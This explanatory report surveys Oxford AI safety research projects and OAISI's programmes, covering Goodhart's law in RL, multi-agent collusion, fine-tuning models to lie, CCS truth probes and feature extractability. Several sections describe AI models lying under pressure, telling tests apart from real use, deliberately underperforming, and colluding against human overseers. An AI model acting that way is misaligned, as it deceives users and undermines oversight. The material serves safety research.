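Karwowski and colleagues used the same geometry to decide when to stop training. The designer first has to set an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should then stop before the first step for which

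(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

In the example, the proxy's arrow is about 1.04 long. The policy gains 1.04 in proxy return for each unit of distance in the middle of the square but only 0.3 along the top. With θ at 43 degrees, the threshold is about 0.72, so training stops at the top side, where the true return peaks at 0.85. If the designer were sure that θ was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be about 0.18 and training could safely continue to the corner.

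The rule is pessimistic because it has to be safe for every true reward within the limit. If the designer still allows for 43 degrees but the true return is 0.5x + y, continuing to the corner would raise that return from 1.15 to 1.5, and stopping early loses that gain.

To find out how common the problem is, the team generated small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees and environments with random transitions. In each one they drew two random rewards and took one as the true reward. They then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, trained policies on each proxy with increasing pressure, and recorded the true return. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell.

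That figure depends heavily on how the team chose the rewards. Real designers do not pick proxies at random, and a sample with more distant proxies would probably have produced a higher rate. The figure also includes falls of any size, and most were small. In the preprint, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported that falls tended to be larger when the angle was wider, as expected from the geometry, but the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of states made no significant difference, which they took as a sign that the problem would remain in more realistic settings.

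The stopping rule prevented every fall in these experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. Losses were highest on the grids with a cliff edge. In the environments with random transitions, the average loss was about 10%, but the median was close to zero, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss. The authors recommended the rule for cases where avoiding a fall matters much more than performing well.

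Readers of the project's post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, raised a more basic objection. John Wentworth argued that in the familiar cases of Goodhart's law, the proxy fails to generalise and stops tracking the goal altogether once behaviour changes. His example was a British reward for dead snakes, which matched its aim reasonably well while people hunted wild snakes but led people to farm snakes instead.

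A co-author of the paper largely accepted the point. The angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those nobody has encountered yet, so two rewards can look close in everyday use and still be separated by a large angle. The stopping rule would remain valid for the snake reward if the officials set θ high enough, but officials who had not thought of snake farms would have had no reason to do so. The theorem leaves the designer to work out how wrong the proxy might be, which is the hardest part of the problem.

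The researchers suggested making this easier by stopping training whenever the rule detects a danger, so that people could supply more information about what they want before it resumes. They proved that this procedure would reach the best policy for the true reward if the information became accurate enough, but they did not test it on a large system. Another reader doubted that reinforcement learning for language models resembles the smooth path in the geometric argument, so the result may not apply to the systems that now matter most.

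### Collusion between learning agents

In both of Skalse's projects, a single system learns in an environment whose rules stay the same. Hammond's team of four studied several systems that learn at once and respond to one another. The team expected companies to deploy more AI agents that keep learning after release, and thought these agents might learn to collude, jointly benefiting at other people's expense. Collusion could also undermine some safety methods, such as scalable oversight, in which people use AI systems to help check other systems' work. This fails if the checker and the system it checks learn to cooperate against those people.

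According to AI Safety Hub, the team formally defined collusion for partially observable stochastic games. In these games, several agents act repeatedly, each sees only part of the situation, and their combined actions determine what happens next and what reward each receives. Examples include markets and many board and card games. The team then looked for ways to reduce collusion by changing the game. They proposed three such changes to the iterated prisoner's dilemma and proved that each reduces collusion there.

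AI Safety Hub did not describe the three mechanisms individually, but a made-up example shows how changing the payoffs can work. Two firms each set a high or low price in every round. The figures are the firms' profits and their customers' benefits.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | Firm A | Firm B | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| High | Low | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Low | High | 5 | 0 | 3 |
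| Low | Low | 1 | 1 | 6 |

In a single round, each firm earns more by charging a low price, whatever the other does. It earns 5 rather than 3 if the other's price is high, and 1 rather than 0 if the other's price is low. Both therefore charge low prices and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both charged high prices. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is usually treated as the good outcome. Here cooperation is collusion, because it makes customers pay higher prices.

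Repetition makes collusion possible. Suppose each firm keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, then charges a low price forever. With a discount factor of 0.6, a firm that keeps its price high earns a total of 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. A firm that undercuts earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 6.5, so neither firm gains by undercutting. With these profits, the collusion is stable if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

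If a regulator charges each firm 1 in any round when both prices are high, continued collusion is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, less than the 6.5 from undercutting, so the collusion collapses. The same charge doesn't work on more patient firms. With a discount factor of 0.9, continued collusion is worth 20 and undercutting only 14, so the regulator would have to charge more than 1.6 a round. A regulator could also change what the firms observe, because a firm that never learns the other's price cannot punish undercutting.

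These calculations assume that the firms reason correctly about the future. Agents that learn by trial and error may settle on different behaviour, so the team also tested its mechanisms on independent Q-learning agents. Each agent learns only from its own experience and treats the other as part of its environment. It keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation, and adjusts it a little after every step. Suppose an agent's estimate for charging a high price is 10, it earns 3 from doing so, and its highest estimate for any action in the next situation is 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the update is 3 + 0.9 × 12 = 13.8. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards this target, the new estimate is 10.38.

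This makes learning harder to predict than in Skalse's projects, because each agent's environment changes as the other one learns. AI Safety Hub reported that the experiments supported the theory, but gave no figures. A NeurIPS workshop on the security of multi-agent systems accepted the paper in 2023. The agreement between proofs and simulations is encouraging, but an iterated prisoner's dilemma has only two players with two actions each, and collusion in it is easy to recognise. In a real market, two firms may both set high prices because their costs have risen, and the regulator's charge would then penalise them even though they had not colluded. The team left the cost of such interventions, and their use in more complex games, for later work.

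## What did the Labs projects on language models find?

The other three teams of 2023 studied language models. Developers train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples or with rewards, so that it answers questions or follows instructions. Francis Rhys Ward's team studied how fine-tuning can teach a model to lie. Nandi Schoots's team examined a method for finding what a model internally represents as true, and Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team studied which patterns in its training a model comes to rely on. All three teams used models that are small or old by today's standards. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

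### How the deception team defined lying

Ward defines deception as intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates what counts as intentional with a simple game. One side, which may be strong or weak, chooses whether to defend or retreat, and its opponent attacks only if that side retreats. A weak side may defend to look strong. This bluff is intentional if the weak side would have retreated had it known that the opponent would not attack either way, because it must then have bluffed to influence the opponent.

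It is much harder to say whether a language model believes or intends anything. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Ward and colleagues (2023) gave only an informal argument that a model trained to win an evaluator's approval intends to win that approval. For beliefs, they needed a measure that did not depend on the model's honesty, so they distinguished three kinds.

A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question, while its revealed belief is the one its choices imply. For example, the team told a model that Jeff's doctor wanted him to eat more potassium, and asked whether to suggest a banana or an apple. Suggesting the banana reveals a belief that bananas contain more potassium.

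A model accepts a belief if it acts on the belief when it observes it to be true, and would not do so if it observed the opposite. The team gave a model a short passage, which they treated as its observation, and asked a question about it. They then reversed the passage's meaning and asked again.

| Answer when the passage supports a claim | Answer when the passage contradicts the claim | Conclusion |
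|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | The claim is false | The model is honest |
| The claim is true | The claim is true | Its accepted belief is unknown |
| The claim is false | The claim is false | Its accepted belief is unknown |
| The claim is false | The claim is true | The model is lying |

If a model gives the same answer both times, it may not be using the passage, so the test doesn't show what the model accepts. The model must be using the passage if its answers keep contradicting it, because they could not otherwise be wrong so reliably.

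The team also measured how consistent models' beliefs were, because many philosophers regard fairly consistent beliefs as a mark of an agent. They tested stated beliefs with paraphrases of 10 factual questions, and revealed beliefs with 10 scenarios for each of 12 propositions. The largest original GPT-3 model, davinci, did no better than chance, scoring less than 10% on the paraphrases and about 50% on the two-option scenarios. Versions of davinci fine-tuned to follow instructions scored up to 75% and 80% respectively. GPT-4 exceeded 90% on both tests when the team used techniques such as showing it worked examples, letting it reason step by step or taking the most common of five answers.

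These results were preliminary, and the trend was uneven. For example, the best versions of davinci beat the newer GPT-3.5. Many of the paraphrased questions were also obscure, and the team suspected that the smaller models lacked the knowledge to answer them. A model that guesses will give inconsistent answers however agent-like it is, so the rise in consistency is weak evidence that larger models are more agent-like.

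### Training with a biased evaluator

Developers often fine-tune models on human judgements, and people make systematic mistakes. To study the consequences, Hofstätter and colleagues built a judge with a known bias. They used GPT-4 to add questions about fruit to an existing set of reading-comprehension questions, then trained two judges from the language model Llama 2 7B. They trained one on correct labels and the other on labels that were reversed for the fruit questions, so that the second judge approved false answers about fruit and true answers about everything else.

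The team used the biased judge to fine-tune models ranging from the small, openly available GPT-Neo family to GPT-3.5. Some models received a reward equal to the judge's estimated probability that their answer was true. Others trained on answers the judge had approved. Each training set had about 2,600 examples, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were about fruit. The unbiased judge then scored the models on about 2,800 new questions, half of them about fruit.

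Larger models were better at limiting their false answers to questions about fruit. They also needed fewer examples of the judge's mistakes to learn from. GPT-Neo 2.7B got much more approval from the biased judge when 75% of its training questions were about fruit than when 25% were, whereas GPT-3.5 did about equally well at 25%, 50% and 75%.

When every training question was about fruit, models gave false answers on other subjects too, which the team described as lying that generalises. But these models' fine-tuning included no approved true answers, so nothing in it distinguished "answer falsely about fruit" from "answer falsely". The models had not lost the ability to answer correctly. When the team put two truthful examples in the prompt, neither about fruit, the share of true answers rose from 15% to 48% for Llama 2 7B and from 13% to 27% for GPT-3.5.

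The team also tested how the models responded to "Are you sure?" GPT-3.5 fine-tuned without any fruit questions confirmed its true answers and corrected its false ones. When fine-tuned only on fruit questions, it confirmed false answers and retracted true ones, although the team had not trained it to do either. Smaller models confirmed their answers roughly at random.

The evidence that these false answers were lies is weaker. The team found many cases of models contradicting both versions of a passage, even with GPT-Neo 1.3B, and thought such cases were more common in larger models, but did not measure how often they occurred. In one confusing example, GPT-3.5 read that apples have high potassium, correctly answered "No" when asked whether they have low potassium, and then added that apples are not a good source of it.

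In another example, GPT-3.5 called bananas green whether the passage described them as yellow or green. Those answers did not show which colour the model believed they were, so the team tested it with scenarios. GPT-3.5 suggested an apple for a girl who loved yellow and wanted to paint a fruit, but a banana for an artist who wanted to add something yellow to a still life. The banana suggests that the model was lying about the colour, but the apple suggests that it was not. The team's evidence that training had produced targeted falsehoods was much stronger than its evidence about what the models believed.

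### Lying in much larger models

Later researchers have also compared what a model states with a separate measure of what it believes, but in models that nobody had deliberately trained to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave 30 models tasks in which honesty about a fact conflicted with some other aim, then asked them neutral questions about the same fact. They counted a lie when a model's statement in the task contradicted its answers to the neutral questions. Among ten leading models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. A biased judge can therefore lead models to lie, but so can pressure in an ordinary request.

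The evidence on model size and honesty is mixed. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate on the facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The 2025 version of *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* reported that two measures of deception on harmless prompts tended to be lower in larger open models, although size accounted for only about a third of the variation. In the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues tested 16 models and concluded that greater capacity does not always reduce deception.

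These findings do not contradict the Labs result, which was about how well models exploit an evaluator's mistakes, not how often they lie in general. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) interpreted the Labs result similarly, as a sign that more capable models might be better at deceiving only in specific situations.

More recent work on flawed training signals suggests that larger models do not necessarily behave worse. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a lie detector while labelling training data and sent suspicious answers to more trusted, more expensive reviewers. With this defence, undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. However, the result depends on the detector, and they also found that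 it could raise an impractical number of false alarms if its training data differed from the model's.

The Labs team's account of belief faces a more serious problem. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, pointed out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to state a falsehood may come to believe it, or may have learned a reflex without any belief. Either could explain the green bananas. They surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

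They then made 13 models from base models with 27 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They kept only training examples in which this reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. One model learned to believe that the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms for the speaker. This resembles a revealed belief in the Labs project, except that researchers could also read the model's reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks like this one, models trained to believe something about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with a newer one.

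*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing. The test for accepted beliefs has the same weakness. A model that has learned to play a game of giving wrong answers would contradict both versions of a passage, but it would be hard to justify calling every such answer a lie.

The Labs team also assumed that their models could not recognise training or testing and pretend to be well behaved. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that models' internal ability to tell a test from real use grew predictably with size. A model that can do this might behave honestly only in tests, so the assumption is no longer safe for large models.

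### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

If a model's answers may be lies, researchers could try to examine its internal computations instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers usually train a probe on examples they have labelled true or false, which is a problem for questions that people cannot answer reliably.

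Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researcher runs the model on both versions and records its activations, then normalises the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, because the probe could otherwise learn just to recognise the final word.

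The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average, over all pairs, of

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Suppose p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.3. They add up to 1.1, so the first term is (−0.1)² = 0.01. The smaller number is 0.3, so the second term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. The first term is lowest when the two numbers add up to 1. A useless probe that gave 0.5 to everything would make that term zero, but the second term would give it a loss of 0.25. A probe that gave 1 to one version and 0 to the other would have a loss of zero.

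To answer the question, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. An average above 0.5 should mean "Yes", but the loss would be the same if the two numbers were swapped, so training doesn't establish which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues had a way to work this out without labels, and reported a mean accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly.

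The Labs team, one of whose four participants gave an Oxford affiliation, wanted to know what Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) was looking for. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) first corrects two likely misunderstandings. Only the difference between the two versions' activations affects the answer, because the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. True and false statements also do not have to form separate groups inside the model.

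The probe's outputs are also unreliable as probabilities. The team tested probes on two parts of a question-answering model, using yes-or-no questions. Probes on the encoder, which reads the question, were right 52% of the time, while probes on the decoder, which writes the answer, were right 98% of the time. But the encoder probes gave more confident outputs.

### The team's alternative loss

A linear probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. Let *a* be the position of the "Yes" version along this direction, and *b* the position of the "No" version. Fry and colleagues suspected that CCS looks for a direction in which *a* and *b* are far apart but their midpoint stays close to zero. To test this, they wrote a loss that asks for those two things explicitly:

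loss = λ × [average of (a + b)²] − (1 − λ) × [average of (a − b)²]

They called this the Midpoint-Displacement loss. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a central midpoint matters compared with a wide separation. The choice of λ matters in a made-up example with a single pair, whose positions are 2 and −1 in direction A and 1 and −1 in direction B.

| Value of λ | Loss in direction A | Loss in direction B | Preferred direction |
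|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2 | A |

The team tested the loss on five datasets and three models, with separate probes for the encoder and decoder of one model. When they chose λ to match CCS as closely as possible, it was always at least 0.9. The resulting directions had an average similarity of 0.63 to those from CCS, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions would be close to 0. This is fairly high, because the similarity between repeated runs of CCS was only 0.78. The comparison with other methods was less fair, because the team tuned this loss for similarity to CCS but tuned the other adjustable losses for accuracy.

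They then chose λ for accuracy instead.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 64% |
| CCS | 71% |
| Midpoint-Displacement, tuned to resemble CCS | 72% |
| Principal component analysis | 73% |
| Midpoint-Displacement, tuned for accuracy | 76% |
| Ordinary probe trained on labels | 87% |

The 76% looks like an improvement on CCS, but the team used labels to tune a method meant for questions without known answers. They trained three probes with each of 11 values of λ, used the correct answers to see which value worked best on the 600 training examples, and then repeated the search around that value.

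Four of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations account for nearly all of the gain over CCS. In those four, the search gave a λ of 0 or about 0.1, which makes the loss almost the same as principal component analysis, a standard technique that here finds the direction in which the two versions differ most. That technique did about as well in those four cases without any search, but was much worse in some others. In effect, the team had used the labels to choose which kind of method to use for each dataset. Anyone with 600 labelled examples could have trained an ordinary probe and reached 87%. Fry and colleagues suggested that a few labelled examples might be enough to choose λ, or that one value might work across datasets, but tested neither idea.

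The same team also looked for prompts that corrupt a model's answers. According to AI Safety Hub, these prompts reduced the accuracy of CCS too, but it remained relatively high. This gives some support to the hope that a probe can recover information that a model's answers leave out.

### Probes since 2023

A later method removes the need to search for λ. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, cited the Labs paper and argued that a probe should measure the midpoint's distance from zero relative to how much the activations vary in that direction. They could then find the best direction directly with linear algebra, without a random starting point.

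One of their two versions is the Labs loss with λ fixed at 0.5, except that they normalised the activations differently. At that value the loss is half the average of (a + b)² − (a − b)², which simplifies to twice the average of *ab*. It is lowest when the two positions are far from zero on opposite sides. On Llama 2 7B, this version matched the accuracy of CCS almost exactly wherever CCS gave reliable results. This supports the Labs team's basic account of CCS, but suggests that tuning λ was unnecessary.

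Schouten and Bloem also showed why a probe of this kind may find something other than truth. On a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the direction their method ranked highest separated pleasant from unpleasant answers. The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best run of CCS. Any property that tends to differ between the two versions can satisfy the loss, so someone still has to check what the probe has found.

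Researchers have tried other probes, usually trained with labels, on much larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and two other kinds of lie detector on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is encouraging for the general idea behind the Labs project, that models represent truth in a form researchers can read.

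The probes did much worse on the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. One established type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.5. A new type, which reads the activations as the model answers a question about whether it has just lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for lies that were visible there. The researchers concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

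Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors by fine-tuning language models on more realistic lies told by other models. In unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat models that had only received instructions, and larger models with only instructions often did better than the fine-tuned ones.

### Which features does fine-tuning reward?

In the deception project, training models only on fruit questions left it unclear whether the judge favoured falsehoods only about fruit or about everything. Cirstea's team studied this kind of ambiguity directly in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023). They investigated which of two patterns a model follows when both earn the same reward in training.

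In this experiment, a feature is a property that a prompt either has or lacks. The target feature determines which response earns the reward. A misleading feature, which the paper calls spurious, tends to appear in the same prompts but has no effect on the reward. In one task, the team added a rating out of 10 to the start of a film review. They rewarded the model for continuing with positive text if the rating was high and negative text if it was low. In the basic version of the training data, the word "review" appeared beside every high rating and no low one, so the model could earn the same reward by looking for the word and ignoring the rating.

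A feature is easy to extract if the model already represents it in an easily detectable way before fine-tuning. To measure this, the team trained a classifier to detect the feature from labelled examples and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the labels. The number is low if the classifier predicts most labels correctly after seeing few examples. It was 117 bits for the misleading feature, the word "review", and 207 for the target, the high rating. Dividing 117 by 207 gives the target's relative extractability, 0.57. A value below 1 means that the target is harder to extract than the misleading feature.

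The team then tested the model on prompts that had only one of the two features, to see which it had relied on. They also repeated the training with different shares of counterexamples, which are prompts with the misleading feature but not the target. The results for six tasks with the smallest GPT-2 model were as follows.

| Target feature | Misleading feature | Relative extractability of target | Counterexamples needed |
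|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

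The last column gives the share at which the model earned a high reward on prompts with only the misleading feature. Relative extractability predicted this share well. The tasks with hyphens and spaces are especially helpful because they use the same two features in opposite roles. The model easily learned to follow the hyphen when it was the target, but needed a great many counterexamples to stop following it when it was misleading. If the hyphen had mattered only because the team rewarded it, swapping the roles should have made less difference.

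The model did not always learn the right rule from counterexamples. They show that the misleading feature is not enough by itself, but not how to respond when the target feature appears without the misleading one. For most tasks in which the target feature was hard to extract, the model still did badly on such prompts. It may have memorised a response to each kind of prompt it had seen without learning which feature mattered.

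Too many counterexamples could cause a different failure. When counterexamples made up half the training data in the task with spaces as the target, a quarter of the prompts had both features and a quarter had neither, so negative text was the right response to 75% of the prompts. The model did badly on prompts with both features, apparently because it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

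The team found the same general pattern with a much smaller model that produced sequences of digits, and with GPT-2 models rewarded according to the toxicity of their text. Charles Lovering and colleagues had already found this pattern in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct answers. The Labs team showed that it also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although the results were less reliable.

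The evidence has several weaknesses. The trend across six tasks could partly reflect other differences between the tasks. The team excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. They considered this normal practice, but it means the results describe only successful training. The largest model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. The team lacked the hardware to measure extractability for it, so they used the figures from the smaller GPT-2. AI Safety Hub added that the fine-tuning was short, and that a longer stage might teach a model new concepts instead of drawing only on those it already had.

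The project was motivated by the worry that reinforcement learning might produce a deceptive model when its trainers wanted an honest one, but its experiment involved hyphens and spaces, which are very different from honesty. The lie-detector experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues is closer to that worry and included a model about 500 times the size of GPT-2 Large. Models in that experiment could win approval by being honest or by lying without being caught, and the larger models used the second strategy less often. This result fits the idea that what a model learns depends on which rewarded strategy is easiest for it, but the experiment did not test extractability.

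Cooney and colleagues trained larger models to hide their abilities by doing badly on mathematics questions in English but normally on those in other languages. On unfamiliar questions, including one disguised as a puzzle from a hedge-fund interview, the models reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. They had evidently learned to recognise mathematics in general and not just the wording of their training questions. GPT-2 had often failed to learn much simpler rules, so its failures are a poor guide to what a larger model will learn. But Cooney and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and did not set two features against each other, so their results don't show whether the Labs team's measure would still predict the outcome in a model of that size.

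## What does the Oxford AI Safety Initiative run?

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) teaches newcomers about AI safety and regularly brings together researchers in Oxford. Its most demanding programme is ARBOx, a two-week technical course. Labs offered supervised research, but OAISI has left most work of that kind to other organisations.

### A student committee and its first employee

When the Safety and Governance team became independent in the summer of 2024, OAISI set out to help people already working on safety in Oxford do more and better work. It also aimed to bring in new people, "primarily Oxford students", and help them build skills. The two groups need different activities, since a doctoral student who already studies AI has little use for an introductory course, and most first-year students would struggle to follow a research discussion.

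At first a committee of students did all this alongside their degrees. Around spring 2025 the president was Rohan Selva-Radov, a second-year undergraduate in philosophy, politics and economics. According to OAISI, the other members ranged from Arjun Khandelwal, a first-year undergraduate, to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a doctoral student in computer science.

In June 2025 the committee advertised for its first employee. OAISI's *Operations Manager* describes a full-time, entry-level job covering day-to-day operations and finances, fellowships and events, and publicity. Applicants had to have run events successfully but didn't need prior knowledge of AI risks. The committee wanted to reach more people early in their careers and help them contribute to AI safety sooner. An employee can also keep the accounts and contacts in order from one year to the next, which is harder for students because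 they have exams, go home in the vacations and graduate.

By early 2026 OAISI had a Programme Manager, Juliana Eberschlag, a philosophy graduate of Queen's University in Canada. The job covered operations, community building and programme design, so it may be the one advertised in June under a new title, though OAISI has not confirmed this. OAISI's *Get Involved!* lists the Programme Manager as the first contact for newcomers.

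James Lester, a master's student in economics, had become president. Farrugia-Roberts and Louis Thomson, a recent graduate in computer science and philosophy, were still on the executive committee, and Selva-Radov had become an advisor. Four of the six people listed the previous spring were therefore still involved. OAISI also took applications for a larger General Committee for the 2025–26 academic year. It is unclear how the two committees divided the work or who chose the president. Lester was in the first year of a two-year degree in spring 2025 and should have finished it in the summer of 2026, so the group has probably needed a new president since.

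### What OAISI runs in term

OAISI's main programme for beginners in early 2025 was the AI Safety Fellowship, a six-week discussion course. Cohorts of five to eight people met with a facilitator for about two hours a week. In the first three weeks, everyone studied the reasons for expecting serious risks from advanced AI. Those accepted for the second half then joined a technical or governance cohort, depending on their background and interests, and spent three weeks studying ways to reduce the risks.

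The course replaced a Strategy Fellowship that ran the previous autumn with similar aims. OAISI wanted people with a technical or policy background who wished to judge the case for working on extreme risks, and people who were already worried and wanted to understand the field properly. Including the first group is sensible because a cohort of only convinced members has little reason to test the arguments.

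OAISI's fellows did all their reading during the sessions. The reading course that Oxford's first group used in 2022 also had 12 hours of meetings, an hour and a half a week for eight weeks, but its participants read at home as well. OAISI's fellows must therefore have covered less, but everyone had done the reading before the discussion, and the course added little work for students with essays due. The governance track also gave policy students three weeks on their own subject, compared with one in the 2022 course.

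OAISI paid the facilitators by the hour. The facilitators arranged meeting times, answered questions between sessions, and brought printed readings and snacks. They could take on either half of the course or both, which made it easier to find a technical specialist for one cohort and a policy specialist for another.

People who preferred to build something could come to the project evenings, which ran every Thursday in term from six to nine. OAISI offered pizza, project suggestions and a group to work in, but did not promise a supervisor. Khandelwal, who helped run the evenings, called them a coworking group. Someone who attended every week of an eight-week Oxford term would have spent 24 hours on a project, compared with 480 hours for a full-time participant in the 2023 round of Labs, working 40 hours a week.

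The lack of a supervisor matters more than the difference in hours. Friends at the same table can help with a programming error, but they are less likely than a supervisor to know that someone has already published the same experiment. A project evening is an easy way for students to find out whether they enjoy the work, and they lose nothing by stopping after three weeks, but it is a poor substitute for a placement if they want to produce a paper. OAISI directs people who already know the basics to three outside programmes where they can start building a research portfolio. These programmes, FIG, MARS and SPAR, all place people on projects with mentors.

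OAISI held Technical Roundtables on Monday evenings for people already doing research. Over dinner, they discussed new developments in technical AI safety. Researchers had to apply to attend, which presumably kept the conversation at a level useful to specialists. Those visiting Oxford could also get in touch to meet the group.

OAISI held fewer introductory talks than the 2022 group, whose founders had run nine speaker events by September of their first year. It listed one series of talks, at the beginning of October, when new students arrive. The speakers were Orshi Dobe, Michael Aird and Suryansh Mehta, the founder of FIG. This is close to the later organiser's advice that two or three talks a year would be enough to attract newcomers. OAISI also held a symposium on communication, media and advocacy, a part of AI safety to which the technically minded founders of the 2022 group had given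 little attention.

### ARBOx

ARBOx (Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford) is a full-time, in-person course for people who can already program. Participants hear a lecture in the morning and then program in pairs with help from teaching assistants. Experts give short talks at lunch, and there are socials in the evenings. The material comes from ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a longer course in London.

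A former teaching assistant on ARBOx recalled the schedule of the summer 2025 round in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*.

| Day | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolutional networks, which process images | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Transformers, the design behind today's language models | Reinforcement learning |
| 3 | Induction circuits | Project |
| 4 | The circuit for indirect object identification | Project |
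| 5 | Another interpretability topic, probably sparse autoencoders | Project |

*Apply to ARBOx2* (2025) says that half of OAISI's ARBOx2 course was spent on mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to work out, component by component, how a neural network produces its outputs. Three of the ten days covered it directly, and the two days before them were preparation.

### Building GPT-2 small

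In every round whose syllabus OAISI has published, participants build GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It is very weak by today's standards, but it has the same basic parts as many larger models and runs on an ordinary computer.

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a table that gives each one a list of 768 numbers. It adds another list that depends on the token's position in the text, since "dog bites man" would otherwise look the same as "man bites dog". The lists then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, and adds its results to the lists without replacing them. Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward network works on each token separately. At the end, the model turns the last token's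 list into a probability for every token that could come next.

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, with about 39 million in the vocabulary table and about 7 million in each of the 12 layers. Participants can check their version by loading OpenAI's published parameters into it. If they have built it correctly, it should give the same predictions as the original.

Each attention head (GPT-2 small has 12 per layer) multiplies a token's list by three learned tables to produce three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value. The query represents what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key represents what kind of information a token has, and the value is the information the head will copy.

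Suppose a head is processing "cat" in "The hungry cat", and the query for "cat" is (2, 0, 1, 1). To compare it with a key, the head multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The key for "hungry" is (1, 0, 1, 1), which gives 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. The head then divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, here √4 = 2, because long lists would otherwise produce very large scores. Keys in GPT-2 small have 64 entries, so its heads divide by 8.

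Next, the head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results, which is 11.11 in this example.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| hungry | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
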